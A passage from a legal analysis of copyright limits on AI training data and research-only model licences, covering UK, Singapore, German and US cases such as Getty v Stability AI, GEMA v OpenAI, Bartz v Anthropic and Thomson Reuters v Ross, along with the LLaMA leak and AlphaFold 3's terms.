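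In its *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Law considers that the ban on other uses applies to the training phase, when developers use works to improve a program, and "does not cover the eventual use of the AI model". It therefore rejects some people's argument that developers who train a generative model break the condition because they also use the works to generate output. It adds that the exception does not excuse output that infringes copyright. The consultation, which closed on 5 November 2026, also asked whether the act needs clearer wording on these points and on lawful access.

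A Singapore court could still disagree with the ministry, but the ministry's reading fits the wording of the act, which restricts the use of "the copy". On this reading, a company that keeps its training files to itself and sells only the model has respected the limit, provided the model does not contain copies of the files.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty admitted it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Singapore's Ministry of Law notes that Getty also dropped its claim about infringing output after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced the examples.

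The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that others have made. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the issue as whether importing the model into the UK and distributing it there was unlawful because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that Getty argued that the statute did not require the weights to contain copies of its photographs, and did not argue that they did.

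The High Court ruled against Getty on 4 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible item like model weights could be an "article" under the act. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, that Stable Diffusion neither stored nor reproduced Getty's works, and that exposing the weights to infringing copies during training did not make the model an infringing copy.

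Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted by Tobitt). She did not rule on whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she had wording added to her order to make this clear.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) considered what would happen if Getty won the appeal. Stability AI imports and distributes the weights in the UK only when people download them. Its web service runs on servers abroad, so a ruling for Getty would presumably not cover it, and the company could move its British customers to that service.

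### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court held that a model can contain copies. GEMA, the German music rights society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and several children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. The published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data.

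GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a particular verse. The chatbot produced slightly altered lyrics without searching the web. For some of the tests, the lawyers used a custom version instructed to act as an expert that knew all lyrics and could recite them correctly. Those instructions may have encouraged the model to recite, but they did not contain the lyrics, so the lyrics had to come from the model.

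The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised them. It held that this was reproduction under German copyright law, because the lyrics were physically fixed in the models and could be made perceptible again, if only indirectly. It was enough that the models' parameters contained the lyrics, even though training had broken them up. The court did not require anyone to find a separate file or group of numbers that held each song.

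LG München I also refused to apply the general mining exception to the training. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output because the users' simple questions had not provoked it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of the nine songs in its models and in the chatbot's answers, to disclose its revenue from these acts and to pay damages. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

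### The music generator ruling of July 2026

The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs from written instructions. The case concerned the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" and five complete works, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". According to LG München I (2026), Suno copied the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloading, and trained its model in the United States.

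GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody. It repeated the same instructions between 4 and 176 times for each song and chose the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than a chatbot reciting a lyric when asked, because up to 176 attempts leave more room for chance. But a close match to a melody nobody had supplied is still hard to explain unless the model had learned it.

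The court forbade Suno to copy the songs in the United States to train such a model, to store them as parameters in Germany, or to offer the German public a service based on that model. Suno's website ran in the United States, but its service for German users stored the model on servers in Germany to reduce waiting times. This makes Taylor Wessing's way around a British ruling less secure, because a service that appears to run abroad may still keep a copy of its weights in the country where its customers live.

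### How far the limits reach a model

The London and Munich judgments conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the claimants presented different evidence. Getty argued about the meaning of "infringing copy" and did not try to show that Stable Diffusion had memorised its photographs. GEMA chose songs whose lyrics a chatbot could reproduce and submitted the outputs to the court. A British judge with similar evidence might well find that a model contains copies, and a German judge might find none in a model that cannot reproduce any of its training works.

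If this is right, a limit on research copies applies to a model only for the works it has memorised. The Munich judgment notes that a model is especially likely to repeat text that appeared on many websites in its training data. A songwriter with a famous hit therefore has a good chance of proving that a model contains a copy, while a photographer whose picture appeared once has very little chance. The pothole model classifies road surfaces and produces no pictures, so the photographers would have almost no way to show that its weights contained their work. That means the laboratory could probably transfer the weights to the spin-out, even in Britain.

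Getty's argument on appeal works only if making the model infringed copyright, or would have done so had it happened in the UK. For a British laboratory, the argument would therefore matter mainly if the claim to be doing research was false. A laboratory that trains a model properly under section 29A infringes nothing, and selling the weights later does not obviously change that. But if the laboratory planned a product from the start, section 29A never covered its copies. On Getty's argument, the weights could then be infringing copies, and anyone who sells them could be liable even if the model has memorised nothing. Rightholders would then have a much stronger remedy against data laundering than they have now, although they would still have to prove that the laboratory had planned a product.

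In Singapore, the difficulty is the condition on supplying copies. The Ministry of Law accepts that a model can memorise works that appear too often in its training data, and treats this as a problem of infringing output. A court that followed the Munich ruling could instead hold that a company supplies copies of the memorised works whenever it hands over the model's weights. In Japan, the same model might fall under Article 49 once customers can read the lyrics it has stored, since they would then be enjoying the songs.

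### What each rule encourages

The British rule gives a company a reason to present its work as research, or to let a university do the copying. A rightholder who suspects this has to prove what the university intended, with little access to its internal papers. The ban on transfers makes the arrangement less useful because the company cannot receive the dataset, though the company can still receive a model. The rule also discourages honest researchers. A laboratory with an industrial sponsor may avoid mining altogether because it can't be sure a court would call its purpose solely non-commercial.

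A company in Japan or Singapore has much less reason to disguise its purpose, because it can openly copy and analyse the works itself. Purpose still matters there, but courts can judge it largely from what the company does with the copies, such as whether it publishes them or passes them on. The Singapore Academy of Law sees little reason to read "purpose" in section 244 as meaning anyone's private intentions.

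Singapore's simple rule leaves copyright owners with less control. They cannot use a contract to forbid the analysis, and a robots.txt file has no legal force. The ministry recommends that they put their work behind a paywall and charge for access. That suits a newspaper archive better than a photographer who has to show pictures publicly to find buyers. Under the British rule, a company copying the pictures in Britain for a product would at least have to ask the photographer first.

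That last condition weakens the British rule considerably. Getty could not pursue its training claim without evidence of copying in the UK, and the judge then allowed the finished model into the country. A country that restricts copying but admits models trained elsewhere does little to protect its photographers and puts its own developers at a disadvantage. Permissive laws also have a territorial limit. The Singapore Academy of Law warns that section 244 covers only acts done in Singapore, and that a developer sued abroad probably could not use it as a defence. This risk is real, since the Munich court in the Suno case was willing to prohibit copying that took place in America.

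British ministers have tried to make the law more permissive. On 28 June 2022 the government announced that it wanted a text and data mining exception for all purposes, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK Government Moves Forward with a Text and Data Mining Exception* (2022) reported. In December 2024 a new government consulted on an exception from which rightholders could opt out, much like the EU's. Neither plan has become law. The official text of section 29A in the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* still requires a non-commercial purpose and has no amendments waiting to take effect, so a company cannot rely on it to copy protected works in Britain for training a commercial model.

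## The United States: books copied for research and models sold as products

The United States has no text and data mining exception like those in Europe, Britain, Japan and Singapore. Scientists there who copy works for analysis mostly rely on fair use, a general defence equally open to companies, critics and teachers. The Copyright Act lists research as an example of a purpose that can be fair, but it sets no conditions that a laboratory could meet in advance to ensure its copying is lawful. A judge decides each case on its facts, often years after the copying.

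### The four factors

Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) list the four factors that a court has to weigh:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is;
- the likely effect on the potential market for the work.

Under the first fair use factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, which roughly means that it serves a different purpose from the original. They weigh this against any commercial motive.

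The Supreme Court explained in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that this factor applies to each use separately. Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one to a magazine publisher. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, because magazines also license photographs like hers to illustrate articles. It gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been free to make the portraits, and it accepted that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

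A court can therefore judge research and a later sale separately. If the pothole laboratory copied its four million photographs in America, it would have to justify that copying by what it was doing at the time. The spin-out would have to justify any copies it made itself, and losing would not make the laboratory's earlier work unlawful.

The spin-out could also win, because a profit motive is only one consideration. UpCodes, a for-profit company, publishes technical standards that governments have made law. In 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, considered a standards body's claim against the company. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the court thought UpCodes's defence would probably succeed because three of the four factors favoured it. U.S. Copyright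 Office's *ASTM v UpCodes Inc* reports that the judges saw a "clear and significant" public benefit in making the law available, but lacked enough information about the harm to the standards body's sales.

### Research copying inside a company: the Texaco case

In the leading case on research inside a company, publishers of scientific journals sued the oil company Texaco over articles that its several hundred scientists had photocopied. Both sides agreed to focus the case on one scientist picked at random, Donald Chickering, who had copied eight items from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly to file for later.

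In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled two to one that this was not fair use. The majority accepted that Chickering was doing research and that Texaco's profit from any single photocopy was remote. But they thought he had made the copies to have his own set of articles, which is the same reason a company buys another subscription. The publishers were also losing fees they could realistically have collected, because they already sold photocopying licences through a central agency. The dissenting judge regarded such copying as an ordinary part of scientific work. The majority limited their ruling to systematic copying by an institution and left open what a scientist may copy for personal use.

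So a company's scientists can rely on fair use, but a research purpose does not excuse a copy that replaces a purchase. A dataset for training a model is harder to classify, because nobody at the company reads the books in it. The part of *Texaco* about licences may matter more for AI, because publishers now sell training licences and argue that every unlicensed training run costs them a fee. This argument is partly circular, since a rightholder could defeat almost any fair use by offering to license it. The *Texaco* majority tried to avoid this problem by counting only markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, but it is debatable whether the market for training licences qualifies.

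### Books3

The best-known research dataset of books is Books3, which contains the plain text of 196,640 books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, published it in 2020 so that researchers outside OpenAI would have book data similar to what OpenAI had used for its models. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, then included Books3 in the Pile, a free collection of 22 datasets for training language models.

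Jewitt and colleagues write that the books came from the pirate library Bibliotik and that the rightholders had not consented. The dataset still circulated under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. Both academics and companies used it. Jewitt and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and the financial model BloombergGPT among the models trained on Books3, and they traced the Pile to 2,139 applications. The Danish Rights Alliance forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, after these companies had used it.

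There is little reason to think the research purpose was a pretence. Presser had no product to sell, and the companies took what he had published for everyone. Unlike LAION-5B, Books3 contained the works themselves and not just links, so everyone who downloaded it received pirated copies and needed a copyright defence for having them.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, around the time of its founding, and then took more than seven million books from two larger pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk, cutting off the bindings, scanning the pages and discarding the paper.

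Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025, considering each of Anthropic's uses of the books separately. He held that training was highly transformative. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books. They did complain that it would lead to competing works, which he compared to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He also found the scanning fair, because Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with one digital file.

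Alsup reached the opposite result on the pirated copies. Anthropic had kept them, including books it had decided not to train on, as a permanent library for whatever use it might find. He held that a plan to train models later did not excuse this. He also doubted that any company could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it, even if it used the file for training immediately.

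Alsup then allowed a class action over the two larger libraries. He excluded Books3, partly because its records did not identify the books reliably enough. As a result, the dataset that began as a research project played almost no part in the compensation.

The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The judge overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). Several people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book, which implies roughly half a million books.

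The settlement is far more than the books would have cost. American law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim a fixed sum instead of proving a loss, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For half a million books, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. The size of the settlement therefore reflects the danger these fixed sums pose to a company that copies in bulk, not what the authors lost.

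The settlement covers how Anthropic acquired the books. *Historic Anthropic Copyright Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), a statement by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, describes the claims as concerning "unlawfully acquiring books". Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. Alsup's ruling that training was fair use remains in place, although Silicon Canals points out that it does not bind other courts.

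### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence grew out of a student project. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered an IBM competition with an idea for a program that could answer legal research questions, then founded the company to sell one. Lawyers typed in questions in plain language, and the program returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright.

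Ross's program needed examples of questions and good answers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, argued that it had refused to license Westlaw's content to Ross and that Ross then got it through a contractor, LegalEase, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content...*.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, writes that the contractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors place above each opinion. The passages they graded as great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial court compared the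 texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use to a jury, but he later revised his opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial (Bibas, 2025). The Third Circuit affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

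Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross pointed out that it used the headnotes only in training, so its customers never saw them. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...* quotes her reply that this was an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a product for the same purpose.

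Brinsa (2026) explains her reasoning more fully in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross compared itself with Google, which had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool for books. But Google's tool could lead readers to buy a book, whereas Ross wanted its customers to leave Westlaw. Ross also cited cases in which courts let programmers copy software to make their own programs work with it. The court answered that those programmers had no other way to do it, while Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions. Using the headnotes was quicker, but "ease is not a justification for copying".

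The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because headnotes are published and mostly factual. On the third, Ross argued that it had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. The fourth factor went against Ross because Ross was building a market substitute for Westlaw.

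The ruling leaves little room for a company to defend the training of a planned product as research and development. The Third Circuit judged Ross's training by the product it was for, whereas the Hamburg Regional Court refused to judge the making of a dataset by its later use. The facts explain much of the difference, since LAION had no service of its own to sell, while Ross's advertisements compared its product with Westlaw. A non-profit that builds a dataset for one company's planned product could still be liable under the American approach, but probably not under the Hamburg one.

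Using a contractor did not protect Ross either. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase had copied. So a company that orders a dataset is in a much weaker position than one that finds a dataset on the internet, even though in both cases someone else copied the original source.

Reactions to the decision were predictable. Madigan (2026), a lawyer for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, sees the decision as a threat to the companies now defending similar cases in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, criticises both halves of the ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a phrase if there are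 only a few ways to express the idea. The objection is serious because an accurate one-sentence summary of a legal rule can't vary much.

Ross's program generated no text of its own, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. The decision is compatible with the *Bartz* ruling on training. Alsup thought Claude did something different from the books it learned from, while Montgomery-Reeves thought Ross's product did the same job as Westlaw.

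### The Copyright Office on non-profit datasets

The Copyright Office advises Congress but does not decide infringement cases. In a 2023 public inquiry, it asked how fair use should apply when someone adapts a research dataset or model for commercial use, and whether it matters if an AI company paid for the research. It published its views in May 2025 in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training.

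In the Office's view, a use is commercial if it furthers a commercial purpose, and the organisation's legal form does not settle the question. A non-profit that gathers books to supply a company's product can be acting commercially, and a company's laboratory can do non-commercial research. This is a better test for data laundering than the German one, under which LAION's free publication of its dataset counted heavily in its favour, but it is harder to apply because a judge has to find out what the non-profit and the company had agreed. If they had no agreement and the company downloaded the dataset later, the non-profit's own use remains non-commercial and the company has to defend its own copying.

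The report describes two fairly clear cases. Non-commercial research is likely to be fair if the resulting model cannot reproduce parts of the works. Copying from pirate sources is unlikely to be fair if the aim is to generate competing content and licences are reasonably available. Most commercial models fall between these two cases. The Office also thought that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case by itself, a milder position than Alsup's.

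### Breaking digital locks for text mining

A university that buys an e-book often cannot mine it, because the publisher has encrypted the file. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to break the encryption, even for a lawful use of the text. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. In 2021, the Librarian first granted one for text and data mining of e-books and films, and renewed and widened it in 2024. In the same round, the Office declined to recommend an exemption for people who test AI systems.

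The text-mining exemption comes closest in American law to a fixed research-purpose permission. It covers researchers affiliated with a non-profit institution of higher education, along with students and technical staff working at their direction. They may break digital locks only for scholarly research and teaching. The institution must own the copies or hold a licence with no time limit, so a rented film or a yearly e-book subscription does not qualify. The researchers may read or watch the works only to verify their findings.

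The institution also has to protect the collection. It can agree on security measures with the copyright owners, or it can use the measures that protect its own most confidential information. If it uses its own measures, it must describe them to any owner who makes a reasonable request. Until 2024, outside researchers could use the collection only to collaborate on a project or to replicate its results. Researchers at other non-profit universities can now use it for their own projects, through a secure connection and with a personal login, but the institution still can't distribute the files.

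These limits exclude many people who do real research. An independent scholar cannot use the exemption, and neither can a company scientist, even for a study unrelated to any product. But the conditions make it very hard for the collection to become another Books3, because it stays on the university's servers. The conditions deal much less with models that researchers train on the collection. If the researchers later sold such a model, a publisher could argue that they had never broken the locks solely for scholarship. Like a rightholder in Britain, the publisher would then have difficulty proving that the researchers had already planned to sell it when they broke the locks.

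The exemption removes only the ban on breaking locks. The researchers still need fair use to justify the copies they make afterwards.

### Common Crawl as a supplier

Companies get much of their text from Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that LAION also used. Gil Elbaz, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. Its crawler collects web pages, which anyone can download for free.

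In a 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation, Stefan Baack examined 47 large language models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% used a filtered version of Common Crawl's data. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both train commercial models, each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. It is hard to call this laundering, because the relationship is public and the archive existed for more than a decade before these companies had products to train. But the archive now serves commercial training on a scale that research use alone would not explain, and under the Copyright Office's test, a court would consider that commercial purpose as well as Common Crawl's non-profit status.

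Unlike LAION, Common Crawl distributes the text itself. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive contains many articles from newspapers that charge for access. Some news sites send the whole article to the visitor's browser with a program that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler does not run that program, so it captures the full text. The organisation replied that it collects only publicly accessible pages and does not log in to websites or evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true, so it is hard to say whether a company that trains on those articles obtained them properly.

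### Should liability follow how the data was obtained?

Jewitt and colleagues summarize *Bartz* as "liability followed provenance". Many people want this to be the general rule, so that a developer's liability depends on how it got the data, regardless of what the project was called.

This rule would be much easier to apply than one about motives. Download records and invoices show where a book came from, while the purpose of a research project may be known only to the people who ran it. Companies would also gain nothing by routing pirated books through a research group, because the books would still be pirated. And companies can comply with the rule, as Anthropic showed when it bought and scanned printed books.

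But it fits *Ross* less well. Ross's staff had tried to get into Westlaw under false pretences, and one employee posed as a lawyer working alone. According to Brinsa, the court said in a footnote that this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters. Ross lost mainly because it had built a substitute for Westlaw. It would probably have lost even if it had bought a subscription and copied the same headnotes.

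Judges also disagree about pirated sources. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors sued over books that Meta had taken from pirate libraries. He thought the downloading had to be judged in light of its eventual purpose of training, so a sufficiently transformative purpose can excuse downloading from a pirated source. But he warned that training will often be unlawful if the model's output floods the market for the original works.

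That warning concerns a harm that a rule about sources does not address. A company can buy one second-hand copy of a novel without paying the author anything, train a model on it, and sell the model for years. If the model's output reduces the novel's sales, the company's purchase does nothing to offset the author's loss.

A strict rule about sources would also be hard on academics. At ten dollars each, the books in Books3 would cost almost $2 million, a small sum for Anthropic but more than most university departments can afford. Desai and Riedl accept that a fair purpose does not excuse every way of getting access, and propose that libraries build a secure repository of digitised books. Researchers would pay a modest price to train their models inside it, part of the money would go to authors, and the books would never leave. This is sensible because it removes the main excuse for using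 pirate libraries, but Desai and Riedl acknowledge that Congress may have to pass a law to set the payments. Their simpler alternative is a fee on book sales that would go to authors. In return, the law would allow training on books, even those from pirate libraries.

Desai and Riedl argue that anyone should be able to scrape web material for training unless it is behind a paywall, even if the site's terms or robots.txt file prohibit it. European law gives such prohibitions legal effect against companies, so under this proposal a developer could be allowed to scrape a page in the United States but not in Germany.

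A rule about sources works best as a minimum for universities and companies alike. Neither should be able to take a pirated book when it could reasonably get a lawful copy. A court would still have to ask what the copying was for and whether it replaced something the rightholder sells. The pothole laboratory would probably satisfy both requirements, because it took its photographs from open websites and a list of damaged roads does not replace street photography for a city council. The spin-out could make much the same argument for new photographs, including those whose owners had reserved their rights in a way that would prevent the copying in Europe.

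## LLaMA and AlphaFold 3: models released for research only

A company that owns a model can write its own research-purpose permission. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA, trained partly on Books3, only to approved researchers. A week later, anyone could download it. Google DeepMind released its protein model AlphaFold 3 on stricter terms in 2024, and other scientists soon built versions that companies can use.

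### Meta's licence and the leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presents the model as a way to help researchers who lack the computers to train their own. Meta offered four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, under a non-commercial licence meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". People had to apply for access, and Meta said it would decide case by case. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial research laboratories could all apply, so the condition was more about the purpose of the work than the type of employer.

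Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed users to copy and modify the model for non-commercial research. It prohibited commercial and production use, military work, surveillance and biometrics. The same limits applied to modified versions, anything that incorporated the model, and "any data produced by the Software". A user who broke any term lost the licence automatically, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice.

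On 3 March 2023, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrents let people copy a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice, for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

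### What the licence could do once the weights had spread

On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, about a repository called llama-dl that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total. The original belonged to Shawn Presser, who had also published Books3.

Meta got this result without having to prove its claim. American law protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a notice, so most sites comply. Meta might have had more difficulty convincing a court, because it is uncertain whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. American copyright protects what people create, and the weights are computed by a training algorithm.

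Meta could also have brought claims for breach of contract, but mainly against people who had applied for access. Although the licence treated any use of the model as acceptance of its terms, a judge may hesitate to hold someone to terms they never saw, and Meta would first have had to identify that person. Even a successful claim against the person who leaked the weights would not have recovered any of the leaked copies.

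People with a reputation to protect were much more likely to follow the licence. Ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Training LLaMA on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times.

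The test was small, but it suggests that a research model can be turned into something close to a product for a few hundred dollars. The Stanford group published its data and training recipe rather than making a product, and it asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. It prohibited commercial use because of LLaMA's licence, because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competing ones, and because it thought Alpaca was not safe enough for general use. A start-up would have had similar reasons to be careful, since its investors and customers might ask where its model came from.

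### Llama 2

Meta released a successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). By then the company had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). That is roughly 700 a day, too many to examine closely.

The new licence still had limits, though they had little to do with research. Under Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), a company needed separate permission if its products had more than 700 million users in the month before the release. A start-up that passed that threshold later would not be affected. The licence also prohibited using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Fortune (2023) considered the user limit odd given Meta's praise of open source. Meta kept a user threshold in its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*.

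Meta's new licence names "trained model weights", which the first licence did not mention alongside programs, algorithms, code and software. It also adds a requirement that users delete the model when the agreement ends.

The Llama 2 licence covered only the new model, so it did not legalise products built on the leaked LLaMA weights. But a company that had broken the old terms could switch to Llama 2, so after five months there was little commercial reason to use the leaked model. Meta may have planned a commercial release all along, so it is hard to say whether the leak influenced its decision.

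### AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by binding to proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts these shapes and how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA or potential drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind had launched. The two companies described the model in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release its code or weights.

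Outside scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a web server, which did not allow predictions of how proteins behave with potential drugs. Isomorphic Labs, meanwhile, was applying the model to drug discovery. DeepMind said the restrictions balanced access for research against protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report reposted by Human Progress.

Hundreds of scientists signed a petition for AlphaFold 3's code. Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist who co-wrote the petition, argues in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that a computational tool is hard to evaluate without its code. DeepMind relented and released the code and weights in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone could download the code, but VentureBeat noted that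 access to the weights required Google's explicit permission.

The request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, sets these conditions for the weights and the predictions:

- only non-commercial organisations, such as universities, government bodies and news organisations, may use them, and not for research on behalf of a company;
- users must get the weights directly from Google and may not share them outside their organisation;
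- nobody may use the predictions to train a similar model;
- users may publish predictions, but must state that Google's terms apply to any further use.

Meta would have considered an application from a company's research laboratory, but DeepMind excludes companies even if they want to do pure science. DeepMind also puts a unique identifier in each file of weights so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it, unless someone has removed the identifier. Universities have to organise their computing around these terms. For example, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) tells every AlphaFold 3 user to request and use a personal copy of the weights, even though they share a computing system.

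AlphaFold 3's condition on predictions goes further than most copyright exceptions, which restrict use of the copied works but mostly not of the findings. A biologist who predicts a structure with AlphaFold 3 at her university may not use it in her own start-up. But a drug company that reads about the structure in a journal has not agreed to the terms, and copyright does not protect the shape of a protein, because it is a fact of nature. DeepMind can therefore probably enforce the condition only against people who accepted its terms.

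DeepMind has since relaxed the terms for the code. The project's software page, *AlphaFold 3*, now lists the code under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. A company can therefore run the program, but it has to find or train its own weights.

### The open versions of AlphaFold 3

According to MIT News, the restrictions started a global race to build a version for commercial use. Competitors needed nothing that DeepMind was withholding, because the *Nature* paper described the method and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory-measured structures, is free for any use, according to DeepMind's software page.

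A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 before the end of 2024. They followed AlphaFold 3's approach and then added their own improvements. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* describes Boltz-1 as the first open-source model fully available for commercial use to reach AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The team published the code, weights and training data under the MIT licence.

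The start-up Chai Discovery had already launched Chai-1. Chai Discovery reports a success rate of 77% on PoseBusters, a benchmark that tests how well a model places a small molecule in a protein, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. At first, companies could use Chai-1 through a free website, but the downloadable weights were for non-commercial use only, according to Maginative's *Chai Discovery Releases Powerful New Open AI Model for Molecular Structure Prediction*. On 30 November 2024, Chai Discovery (2024) uploaded weights to a repository under Apache 2.0. In *Chai-1 on Modal*, a user called ljmartin suspects that the interest in Boltz-1 prompted the change. This is plausible, since a research-only licence is much less attractive once a rival gives away a similar model for any use.

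OpenFold3 came later but has more industrial support. The OpenFold Consortium, a group of universities and companies, published a preview under Apache 2.0 in October 2025. It had trained the model on more than 300,000 measured structures and 13 million synthetic ones. The consortium said that Novo Nordisk and Bayer Crop Science were among the companies planning to use the model and adapt it with their own data. The preview did not match AlphaFold 3 on everything, and the consortium listed full parity as a goal for the final model.

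In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an updated version of OpenFold3 with its training data, so others can retrain it from scratch. The update is competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the tasks tested. Predicting how antibodies attach to their targets remains difficult for OpenFold3 and for the field as a whole, which matters commercially because many modern drugs are antibodies.

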